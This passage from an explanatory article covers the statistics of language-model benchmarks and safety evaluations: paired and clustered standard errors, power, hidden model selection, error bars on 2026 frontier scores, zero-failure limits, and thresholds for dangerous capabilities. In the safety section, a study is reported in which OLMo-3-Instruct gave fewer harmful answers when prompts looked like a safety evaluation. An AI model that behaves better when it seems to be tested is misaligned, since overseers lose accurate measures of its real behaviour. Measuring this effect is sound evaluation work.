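| +2 | 6 |
| +1 | 20 |
| 0 | 56 |
| −1 | 14 |
| −2 | 3 |

Miller's clustered formula for a difference uses these passage totals. Their squares add up to 79. B leads by an average of 0.15 questions per passage, so subtracting 100 × 0.15² leaves 76.75. The standard error is √76.75/500 = 1.75 points, so the design effect is about 1.4 for the differences, compared with 2.2 for Model A's own scores. The differences are less clustered because passages that are hard for both models cancel out, leaving only those that suit one model better than the other.

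| Method | Standard error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 2.45 points | 1.22 | 0.22 |
| Paired questions | 1.48 points | 2.03 | 0.042 |
| Exact McNemar test | | | 0.058 |
| Paired questions, clustered by passage | 1.75 points | 1.71 | 0.087 |

The last row is the best one to report, because the first doesn't account for both models taking the same test and the middle two don't account for the passages. A counterpart of McNemar's test for passages, which reverses the sign of each passage's total at random, gives a p-value of about 0.115. This is higher than 0.087 mainly because the totals are whole numbers. B is probably better at reading, but if the two models were equally good, one of them would still lead by at least this much in about one comparison out of ten.

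### The smallest lead a benchmark can detect

A test's power is the chance that it finds a real difference significant. An observed lead is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of repetitions, the true lead must be 0.84 standard errors above this threshold, so the minimum detectable difference is about 2.8 standard errors.

| Method | Minimum detectable difference | Power if B's true lead is 3 points |
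|---|---|---|
| Two separate scores | 6.9 points | 23% |
| Paired questions | 4.1 points | 53% |
| Paired questions, clustered by passage | 4.9 points | 40% |

Even if B really were three points better, an analysis that accounts for the grouping of questions into passages would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. A non-significant result on 500 questions is therefore weak evidence that two models are equal. Detecting a three-point difference with 80% power would require about 950 independent questions, or about 1,340 questions in passages of five.

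Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. Only observed leads above 3.4 points count as significant, so if B's true lead were one point, any significant lead for B would be more than three times its true lead. Miller recommends calculating power before running an evaluation, when the evaluator can still add questions or decide that the comparison isn't worth making.

### Wang's comparison of all pairs

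Most leaderboard readers do not have question-level results, but they can use Wang's study, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, as a substitute. Wang collected millions of question-level results and computed the paired standard error for more than 100,000 pairs of models. Some results came from public leaderboards with one answer per question, such as SWE-bench Verified. For others, such as MATH-500, Wang had about 1,000 sampled answers per question. The plots leave out pairs whose scores differ by more than five standard errors, because their order is clear.

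On most benchmarks, the standard error of a difference was close to the standard error of one score:

SE(B − A) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n).

If two models' scores have equal variance v and correlation r, their difference has variance 2v(1 − r). This equals v when r is 1/2, so the rule is equivalent to assuming that typical pairs have a correlation of about one half. For A and B the rule gives 1.7 to 1.8 points, but the true figure is 1.48 because their scores are more strongly correlated than those of most pairs.

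Wang explains the rule with an idealized case in which both models have the same success rate u on any given question, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution over the questions. Difficulty then cancels in the difference between the models' scores, so all of the variance of the difference is response variance. Each model's independent answer adds u(1 − u), and the sum, 2u(1 − u), averages exactly p(1 − p) over the questions.

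Real pairs came fairly close to that. At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, response noise usually exceeded item noise in comparisons between models. The item part of the standard error was typically less than half the response part on MATH-500, and about a sixth of it for one pair of training runs tested on SWE-bench Verified.

This makes a single answer per question an inefficient design. If the item part has half the standard deviation of the response part, it has a quarter of the variance, and averaging many sampled answers would remove four-fifths of the total variance. An evaluator with one answer per question would need five times as many questions for the same precision. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, Wang puts the smallest significant difference at 11 points for separate scores, 8 points for paired scores, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

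When two models are nearly tied, greedy decoding can give one of them a fixed win that reruns cannot average out. Averaging over repeated sampled answers, however, can reveal differences with little practical value. If model A answers each question correctly 60% of the time and model B 90% of the time, B's average is far higher, but taking the majority of many answers would bring both close to 100%.

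Wang also lists cases in which the rule fails. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance are mostly guessing, so their answers are almost independent and the standard error of a difference can be up to √2 times as large as the rule gives. Two entries from SWE-Fixer, a system for repairing code, did not fit the trend on SWE-bench Verified because they used a deterministic filter where others would have drawn a fresh answer. Low-temperature results with step-by-step reasoning did not follow the rule either. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns sampled answers, and applying the rule to two greedy runs is extrapolation. The study also does not account for clusters, so the rule understates the standard error on a benchmark built from passages.

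### Many comparisons and the best of several

A leaderboard of seven models contains 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about one false finding on average. Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding to 5%. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Zheng applied the method to 14 comparisons, and 11 remained significant. An evaluator who named one comparison in advance does not need this correction.

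The same tests can produce a range for each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. Neuhof and Benjamini adapted tests of this kind in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (ICML 2026) to separate the sources of uncertainty in MMLU. They found that ranks vary substantially between subjects, so first place overall can depend on the mix of subjects.

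Holm's method corrects for comparisons the reader can see, but a developer may also have tested many versions of a model in private and submitted only the best. Suppose Model B was the best of 27 equally good versions. If their scores varied independently, the highest would be about two standard errors above their true accuracy. On a benchmark like this one, that is 3.4 points, which is more than B's lead. However, versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so their scores are correlated, and a correlation of ρ multiplies the excess by √(1 − ρ).

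Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, turned this into a check that outsiders can run. Outsiders don't know how many hidden versions there were or how correlated they were, so the method calculates, for each possible correlation, how many there could be before a published lead was no longer statistically significant. Yang and Chen use 27 as a reference value for this number because Meta reportedly tested that many versions of Llama 4 on another platform before one release.

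The estimated excess depends heavily on which correlation the analyst uses. In one family of Qwen models, the correlation was 0.90 over all individual answers but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking, an equal-weight average of two benchmarks. The smaller benchmark, GSM8K, had under a tenth of the items but supplied 91% of the average's variance, and the versions differed more on it. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92. For the best of 27 versions of Model B, a correlation of 0.46 would imply an excess of about 2.5 points, and 0.92 would imply about 1 point.

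Yang and Chen applied the check to the Open LLM Leaderboard, using the answers of 395 models to 28,659 items. Of the 394 leads of one model over the next in rank, 391 were not significant even without any allowance for hidden versions, and the median z was 0.17. Neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to have similar scores, so this result does not apply to models 50 places apart. Of the three significant leads, the one at third place lost significance once the analyst assumed three versions in total. The lead at first place, with a z of 2.61, stayed significant only if the versions were highly correlated. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, a lead with a z of 3.01 stayed significant under every adjustment that Yang and Chen show.

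Model B's clustered z of 1.71 would barely pass the one-sided test used in that study. If even one other version of Model B had been tested but not reported, accounting for it would make the result fail, unless the two versions were near-duplicates.

### What published error bars measure

Before comparing two error bars, a reader has to find out which source of variation they cover. Meta's Llama 3 report gave unpaired intervals that cover variation from the choice of questions. Arawjo's statsforevals article notes that Anthropic describes recent bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they are standard errors or confidence intervals. Taken literally, this means that Anthropic resampled the attempts at each problem and kept the problems fixed, so the bars show how much the score would vary between reruns. With one answer per problem, such bars would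 have zero width. According to the same article, Scale AI prints a margin that its full leaderboard labels only as a "range".

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) reports both kinds of interval for the same results, which is still rare. The benchmark has 100 programming tasks that engineers wrote for it, and it gives partial credit. Seven models attempted each task five times. Vrdoljak and colleagues say they included the rerun margins so that results could be compared with Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, two other agent benchmarks whose published intervals cover only reruns.

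| Model | Score | 95% margin for the choice of tasks | 95% margin for reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 4.7 points | 1.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 5.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 3.7 points | 0.4 points |

Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points. Opus scored higher on 53 tasks and Astra on 41. If we count only the variation between reruns, the lead is about 2.9 standard errors, so Opus is very probably better on these 100 tasks. If we also count the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the paired 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 9.7 points and the p-value is 0.20, so the lead is not statistically significant. Both conclusions are correct, but a company choosing a model for its own code needs the second one because its tasks will differ from these. Opus's leads over the other five models were significant after Holm's correction.

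The rerun margins are narrow partly because they are for an average of five runs. For a single run they would be √5 (about 2.2) times as wide, and Opus's rerun margin would be 4.2 points, close to its margin for tasks.

Margins estimated from only five run averages are also unreliable. Claude Fable 5.1 has the smallest rerun margin in the table, 0.4 points, although its results varied more within tasks than any other model's, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues explain that the variation averages out across tasks. But if runs are independent, an average over 500 of them should have a standard error of at least 16.9/√500 = 0.76 points and a margin of about 1.5. The published margin is probably so small because the five totals happened to be similar. Wang shows that calculating the variation task by task avoids this problem. In a simulation with 100 questions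 and five runs, the estimate from run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from question-level results.

### Frontier scores of 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of scores without error bars for OpenAI's models and competing ones. Wang's rule, with p set to the average of the two models' scores, gives a rough standard error for each lead.

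| Benchmark | Items | Scores | Lead | Standard error of the lead | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Astra 96.0%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | about 2,500 | Fable 5.1 65.0%, Fable 5 63.8% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools | about 2,500 | Fable 5.1 65.0%, Astra 57.2% | 7.8 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Astra 57.9%, Fable 5.1 55.8% | 2.1 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
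| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | Astra 57.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 37.3% | 20.6 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | Astra 64.6%, Fable 5.1 52.6% | 12.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 |

The count for GPQA Diamond comes from Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a minor benchmark-tracking site. The counts for the two terminal benchmarks come from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. OpenAI states neither the number of attempts nor the temperature for these scores, but they are unlikely to come from single greedy passes. The GPQA Diamond score of 95.3% does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 198, so it is presumably an average over several attempts. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic tells developers to omit the temperature setting for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. Where a developer averaged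 several attempts, the true standard error is smaller than the one in the table.

#### GPQA Diamond

If 96.0% came from a single pass, it would represent 190 right answers out of 198, with a Wilson interval from 92.2% to 97.9%. That range includes every other score in OpenAI's row, the lowest of which is 92.6%. Even if averaging removed four-fifths of the variance of the difference, as on MATH-500, the standard error would fall to 0.65 points and z would be only about 1.1, too small to establish Astra's first place. The lead is less than one and a half questions, and a few faulty answer keys could account for it.

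OpenAI also notes that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result over several settings for how long the model reasons. With one answer per question, Wang's Beta distribution implies response noise of about one point on this test. The best of five equally good settings would then score on average 1.2 points above a typical one, which is more than Astra's lead. Competitors' scores may have gained as much from the same practice, but not necessarily. The order of the top models on GPQA Diamond therefore carries almost no information, though the scores still support the claim that all of them answer more than nine-tenths of the questions correctly.

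#### Humanity's Last Exam

This exam covers expert-level questions in many subjects. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% on about 2,500 of them, with a 95% confidence interval of 63.1% to 66.9%. Its 1.2-point lead over Fable 5 is not statistically significant.

The 7.8-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is far outside sampling error. Wang's rule was not checked on pairs this far apart, but treating the scores as independent gives a z of 5.7, and the least favourable overlap of right answers that the two totals allow gives 4.4. The remaining doubt concerns the tools and software around each model, which OpenAI does not describe for this row. If the choice of tools and software shifts each score randomly and independently, with standard deviation τ, the variance of the difference grows by 2τ², and the lead stops being significant once τ exceeds about 2.7 points. Shifts of that size are plausible for tests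 with tools, so the lead is solid evidence about these two systems as tested but weaker evidence about the underlying models.

TecAdmin also reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, taken from Anthropic's table. That is 9.2 points above the score OpenAI lists for Fable 5.1, and τ would have to exceed 3.2 points to explain the gap.

#### Tests with few tasks

Astra's 2.1-point lead over Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 amounts to less than one and a half tasks out of 66. Even if the whole standard error came from chance in the attempts, ten attempts per task would reduce it only to about 1.9 points, and the lead would remain uncertain. The 20.6-point lead over OpenAI's previous model is well beyond the uncertainty. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the 12-point lead is just past the conventional threshold for statistical significance if each task had a single attempt, and more clearly past it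 if OpenAI averaged several. Astra's advantage there is therefore likely, but its size is very uncertain. Vrdoljak and colleagues cite a similar case on DeepSWE, where four models scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. With 113 tasks, one such score has a standard error of 4.2 points.

Low scores do not remove the problem. In early November, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 206 professional tasks on which the best model scored 12%. By the end of the month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reported GPT-6.2 Astra as the new leader. At a score of 12%, with one attempt per task, a lead must be about 4.4 points, more than a third of the score, to be significant.

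#### One-point leads on an index

News reports often rely on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine evaluations. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59, as narrowly beating Opus 5.5.

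A one-point lead on the index is too small to be statistically significant, given the published weights. Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together make up a quarter of the index, and Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which can remove at most two-thirds of the variance of a difference. For scores like Astra's and a typical pair of models, these two evaluations alone give the difference between two index values a standard error of 0.6 to 1.1 points. A one-point lead would need a standard error below about 0.5 to be significant, and the other seven evaluations increase the standard error further. The nine-point gap that Tom's Hardware reports between Gemini 4 Carbon and Meta's best model would be significant under any plausible standard error.

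By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the index, but only at its highest effort setting, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. One setting lower, the leading models were tied at 62.

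## Safety evaluations: few failures, rare answers and decision thresholds

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 harmful requests, using greedy decoding, and a grader finds no harmful answers. As with a perfect score, the normal interval has zero width, which would imply that the model never gives a harmful answer. For a safety decision, the developer needs an upper limit, the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with 300 harmless answers.

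Treat the prompts as independent random draws from a population, and let q be the share of that population to which the model gives a harmful answer. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)³⁰⁰. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%.

This is the Clopper-Pearson limit with the whole 5% on one side, since the developer needs only an upper limit here. Taking logarithms gives a shortcut. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small q the logarithm of 1 − q is close to −q, so 300q ≈ 3 and q ≈ 3/300. In general, after n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

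The limit falls slowly, so a developer needs about 3,000 harmless answers to lower it to 0.1% and about three million to lower it to one in a million. A single failure among the 300 would raise the limit from 0.99% to 1.57%, and two would raise it to 2.08%. If a service received a million requests like these, up to 9,900 harmful answers would still be compatible with a test of 300 that found no failures.

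### Prompts built from shared templates

Safety prompts are often variants of a shared template. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 templates with ten variants each. If a template's way of disguising a harmful request doesn't work in one variant, it probably won't work in the others either, so the 300 results contain fewer than 300 independent pieces of evidence.

The developer cannot estimate the intraclass correlation from this test and has to get it from other data. Every template has zero failures, so every deviation from the average in the cluster formula is zero, and so is the clustered standard error.

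If we use the correlation of 0.74 that Qiu found for mathematics templates, the design effect for ten variants is 7.66. The 300 prompts are then equivalent to about 39 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 7.4%. This is only a stand-in for the correlation between safety failures, because Qiu's figure describes averaged scores on mathematics problems.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, collected 840 answers from OLMo-3-Instruct, 42 for each of 20 items. Their grader labelled 48 answers (5.7%) harmful, and 29 of those came from one item. Without that item, the harmful rate would fall to 2.4%. The other 19 harmful answers came from seven items. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible across those seven, the cluster formula gives a design effect of about 17 and a correlation of about 0.4 between answers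 to the same item. The standard error of the 5.7% rate is therefore at least 3.3 percentage points, compared with 0.8 if the analyst treats all 840 answers as independent.

| Assumed correlation within templates | Effective number of prompts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 0.4 | 65 | 4.5% |
| 0.74 | 39 | 7.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

The two middle rows are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of a score, not the chance of a perfect score. If the templates' failure rates followed a Beta distribution with a correlation of 0.74, the limit would be 5.3% instead of 7.4%.

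The last row needs no such assumption. A template with ten variants is at least as likely to produce a failure as any one of its variants. If the model fails on a share q of all variants, the chance that 30 independent templates produce no failures is therefore at most (1 − q)³⁰, whatever the correlation. A developer without a good estimate of the correlation can report 9.5% as the upper bound on the failure rate.

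### Rare answers that greedy decoding hides

All of these limits describe greedy behaviour. Suppose that a model's greedy answer to every prompt is harmless, but a sampled answer has a 2% chance of being harmful. A greedy run on 300 prompts will always produce zero failures, and the developer will report an upper limit of 0.99%, about half the failure rate for users who get sampled answers. Adding greedy answers to another 10,000 prompts would lower the limit and widen this gap.

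Sampling one answer per prompt takes about as much compute as greedy decoding and would almost certainly reveal the problem. With 300 prompts and a 2% chance of failure on each, the expected number of failures is six, and the chance of seeing none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or 0.2%. Greedy and sampled results differ much more here than in accuracy benchmarks, where the gap is a few points, because an answer with a 2% probability hardly affects an accuracy score but can be exactly the failure a safety test is meant to find.

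A user can also regenerate an answer many times. If each answer has a 2% chance of being harmful, a user who regenerates it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Sampling several answers to each prompt lowers the upper limit on the harmful rate for those prompts. If ten answers to each of the 300 prompts are all harmless, the upper limit on the average harmful rate over those prompts is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The guaranteed limit for the wider population of prompts stays at 0.99%, because the extra answers do not rule out unseen prompts on which the model always fails. Each prompt is a cluster of ten answers, so the reasoning is the same as for templates.

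Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2025) argued for testing the whole distribution of answers in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*. They studied alignment and unlearning, in which developers try to remove particular information from a trained model. They found that greedy tests could indicate success when sampled answers still leaked the information or caused harm. Their method samples many answers to a prompt and computes limits that hold with high probability. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the answer leaks a secret, it uses the Clopper-Pearson limit.

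For graded outcomes, such as how much of a secret an answer reveals, they use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed distribution of scores can lie from the true one. With n sampled answers and 95% confidence, the true share of answers above any given score exceeds the observed share by at most

√(ln(20)/(2n)).

For 1,000 answers, the margin is 3.9 percentage points. This is wide for rare events because the inequality covers every possible score at once. If the developer chooses one cut-off in advance and none of the 1,000 answers exceeds it, the binomial limit is 0.3%.

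#### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

Few developers can sample three million answers before release, but a popular model will give that many afterwards. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare failures at that scale by extrapolating from smaller tests. For each test prompt, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to study how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

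In a hypothetical set of 1,000 test prompts, 100 have an elicitation probability above one in a million, ten have one above one in 100,000, and one has one above one in 10,000. Each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the probability becomes ten times larger. If that pattern continues, the most dangerous of 100,000 prompts would have an elicitation probability of about 1%. Testing each of the 1,000 prompts once, with either sampled or greedy decoding, would almost certainly produce only harmless answers and would not reveal the trend.

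Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts could predict behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Because the method needs more than a single pass or fail result for each prompt, an evaluator has to either read the model's token probabilities, which works best when the harmful output is a specific string, or sample each prompt many times. The method also assumes that queries after release resemble the test queries, so a trend fitted to known kinds of attack gives little information about a new kind.

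### Prompts chosen to provoke failure

People who write safety prompts look for requests on which a model might fail, so a result of 20% harmful answers does not mean that a fifth of ordinary conversations end in harm. A result of zero does not set an upper limit on the rate in ordinary conversations either.

Suppose one request in 10,000 resembles the 300 test prompts, and the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers to those requests is 0.99%. They then contribute at most about one harmful answer per million requests overall. If the model gave harmful answers to only one in 100,000 of the other requests, which the test did not cover, those would add about ten per million. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a developer has to sample real requests at random, or oversample the risky ones and weight the results back to their true shares.

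The way a developer builds a list of provocative prompts determines what it can estimate. If a program generates attacks and the developer draws 300 of them at random, the 0.99% limit is valid for that program's attacks. The same is true of a random sample from a log of real misuse attempts. With a hand-picked list, the evaluator knows only the results on those prompts and has to argue for any broader claim. Even a valid limit for one attack generator doesn't cover a person who changes tactics after every refusal, because the limit applies to the average prompt and that person is searching for the worst one.

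Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Burnat and Davidson wrote two paraphrases of each of their 20 items and presented each paraphrase as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, or as a standalone request. They collected one greedy answer and six sampled answers to each version. OLMo-3-Instruct gave harmful answers 3.6% of the time under the evaluation wording and 7.1% under the live-user wording. The rate was lower under the evaluation wording for six items, equal for 14 and higher for none (p = 0.024).

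Under the same grader, the effect tended to reverse in three other model families, which refused more when the prompt mentioned a live user. Under a second grader, which checked for unsafe content rather than for help with the harmful task, the effect kept its direction for OLMo-3-Instruct (a gap of 2.5 points), but the contrast between families mostly disappeared. Burnat and Davidson call their study a pilot, and 20 items with one dominant item can't support much more than that. Still, if a safety test halves the failure rate simply by looking like a test, its interval is centred on the wrong rate. A wide interval may still include the rate that users see, but adding prompts narrows the interval and makes that less likely.

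### Testing against a threshold

Developers increasingly tie decisions to thresholds, for example releasing a model only if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of a defined class of prompts. An evaluator applying that rule can either pass the model unless its measured rate is significantly above 1%, or pass it only if the measured rate is significantly below 1%.

With 100 prompts and a 5% significance level, she would need at least four failures to conclude that the failure rate exceeds 1%. To show that it is below 1%, she would need at least 299 prompts with no failures, or 1,000 prompts with at most four. The table gives the chance that a model passes each of these tests, assuming independent prompts and one sampled answer to each.

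| True harmful rate | No significant excess, 100 prompts | Shown below 1%, 299 prompts | Shown below 1%, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99.9% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 99.8% | 22% | 44% |
| 1% | 98% | 5% | 3% |
| 2% | 86% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

If the evaluator looks only for a significant excess over the permitted rate, a model with twice that rate passes 86% of the time. With ten prompts it would pass 98% of the time, which gives developers an incentive to test as little as possible. A finding of "no significant sign of danger" therefore offers almost no reassurance unless the evaluator also states how large a danger the test could have detected. If the evaluator must instead show that the rate is below the permitted one, a small test makes passing harder. A model could never pass with a hundred prompts, because even zero failures leave an upper confidence limit of 3%.

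The stricter rule, however, causes false alarms. With 299 prompts, it holds back a quarter of models whose true failure rate is only 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. Testing more prompts can reduce both these false alarms and false reassurance, as the last column of the table shows. If the number of prompts is fixed, reducing one error increases the other. Requiring 99% confidence instead of 95% takes 459 prompts without a failure, and a model with a failure rate of 0.1% would then pass only 63% of the time.

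Statistics alone cannot justify 5% as the right risk of false reassurance. A false alarm usually means a delay and more testing, while false reassurance about weapons or cyberattacks could do irreversible harm, so a strict level is easy to defend for those risks but would be excessive for a chatbot that occasionally swears. Whatever the level, the evaluator should fix the number of prompts and the rule for retesting in advance. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes the 299-prompt test 5% of the time, but if the developer is allowed up to five attempts in total, each with fresh prompts, the model passes at least once in 23% of cases.

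#### Showing that a new model is no more dangerous

The threshold is often the score of an earlier model that regulators or developers already accept. The test for this comes from medicine, where a non-inferiority trial must show that a new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator computes a one-sided upper limit on the increase in score over the earlier model and checks whether it is below the margin.

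Suppose the invented benchmark of 500 questions measured dangerous knowledge instead of reading, with Model A as the accepted reference and Model B as the new model. B scores three points higher, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on the increase is 3 + 1.645 × 1.75, or 5.9 points. With a margin of two points, B clearly fails, even though the two-sided clustered test gave a p-value of 0.087, which a developer could report as no significant increase.

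B would have failed even if it had scored exactly the same as A, because the upper limit would still have been 2.9 points. To have an 80% chance of passing when the two models are truly equal, the developer would need about 2,400 questions in passages of five. (A developer who plans the comparison has to choose the margin before seeing the scores, since otherwise a margin of six points would look tempting.)

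The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their duties under the European Union's AI Act. A provider can skip some of the work, including external evaluation, if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".

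If a provider took the phrase to mean the benchmark's statistical margin of error, a noisier benchmark would permit a larger increase in dangerous capability. Model B's three-point increase could then be acceptable on 500 questions but not on 5,000. The word "negligible" is evidence against this reading, and the code also requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors. A non-inferiority test with a small, fixed margin would satisfy both requirements, but the code doesn't name that test or give a number for the margin.

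### Repeated attempts at dangerous tasks

One greedy attempt per task can badly understate a dangerous capability, because people who misuse a model can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability x, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − x)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has no chance of solving 50 of 100 hacking tasks and a 20% chance per attempt of solving each of the other 50, but its greedy attempts fail on all 100, for a score of 0%. Its expected score is 10% with one sampled attempt per task and 45% with ten. An evaluator who applied the rule of three to the greedy result would report an upper limit of 3%.

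The relevant figure depends on the threat. Allowing ten attempts is a fair model of an attacker who can tell whether an attempt has worked and loses little when it fails, such as someone guessing the password to a stolen file. It overstates the risk from an attacker who is caught after the first failure, or who cannot tell a working recipe from a useless one.

The EU code requires providers to test at a level that matches the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. One method it gives is adapting the computation available during the test. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compares what eight companies reported about their 2025 models with this requirement. Its entry for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests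 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so these scores are not comparable with single-attempt scores. If all tasks were equally hard, a 10% success rate per attempt would give a pass@5 of 41%.

#### One task, ten attempts

Some evaluations of dangerous capabilities give a model many attempts at one long task, rather than one attempt at each of many tasks as a greedy benchmark does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported 3 completions in 10 attempts at a simulated attack on a computer network in one case, and 6 in 10 in another.

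| Completions | Success rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |

The intervals overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, which compares two counts, gives a p-value of 0.37 for the hypothesis that both sets of attempts had the same chance of success. Ten attempts are therefore too few to show that the higher success rate reflects greater ability.

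For many safety decisions, the exact success rate matters less than whether it is above zero. A single completion proves that the model can complete the attack under the test conditions. Even if the success rate were 11%, the lower end of the interval for 3 of 10, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten failures in ten attempts would be much less informative, because the one-sided upper limit on the success rate would still be 26%.

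These intervals cover only the variation between attempts on one simulated network. An evaluator who wants to generalize to real companies' networks has a sample of one cluster, however many attempts the model makes on that simulation. A benchmark with many tasks, each answered once with greedy decoding, includes the variation between tasks but leaves out the variation between attempts.

### A safety score from one run and from ten

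In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how much a safety score can change between runs. Their tool, SimpleAudit, is meant for organizations, such as a Norwegian public agency, that must choose a model before a suitable benchmark exists. One language model plays the user and probes the tested model over several turns, and another grades the conversation from 0 (a critical failure) to 4. The score is the average grade, rescaled to 0–100.

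The researchers ran each combination of models ten times on eight Norwegian safety and legal scenarios. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single run differed from the ten-run average by an average of 8.3 points. With eight scenarios, changing one grade by one step moves the score by 3.1 points, so a typical run was two to three steps away from the average. Scores for models whose tendency to refuse had been removed settled faster, coming within two points of the ten-run average after three runs.

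The 8.3 points combine changes in the questions, the answers and the grading, because the probing model can ask different questions in each run, so they don't measure greedy decoding's errors alone. Anyone who publishes a single run of such a test as a model's safety score should still expect an error of about this size from run-to-run variation. That error doesn't include any difference that would come from using eight other scenarios.

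Gautam and colleagues also report that the gap shrinks to 0.9 points with nine runs, and conclude that the average of ten runs is stable to within about one point. That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average they are compared with. Leaving out one run shifts that average by a ninth of the run's own deviation, so the gap would shrink from 8.3 points to 0.9 however noisy the runs were. If the scores are roughly normal, a single-run gap of 8.3 points implies a standard error of about 3.5 points for the average of ten runs, and about 5 points for the difference between two models. The researchers' comparisons for a public agency rest on differences of 5 to 20 points. The largest of these are well outside the noise, but a difference of 5 points is only about one standard error.

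The study also shows how grader errors affect a count of zero failures. The researchers measured how often each grader gave a mild label to a conversation that GPT-5 had rated critical or high in severity. The smallest grader did so in 44% of cases and two larger ones in about 10%, while GPT-5 disagreed with itself in 4%. If a grader misses a share m of harmful answers, the evaluator has to divide the upper limit by 1 − m. For 300 answers all graded harmless, the limit rises from 0.99% to 1.1% if the grader misses 10% of harmful answers, and to 1.8% if it misses 44%.

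### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and described its practices as preliminary and voluntary. In their comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University quote its treatment of uncertainty, which includes both response variance and item-sampling variance. According to the draft, the analysis may not account for choices such as prompt format, and high-stakes risk assessments may focus on the best or worst case instead of the average.

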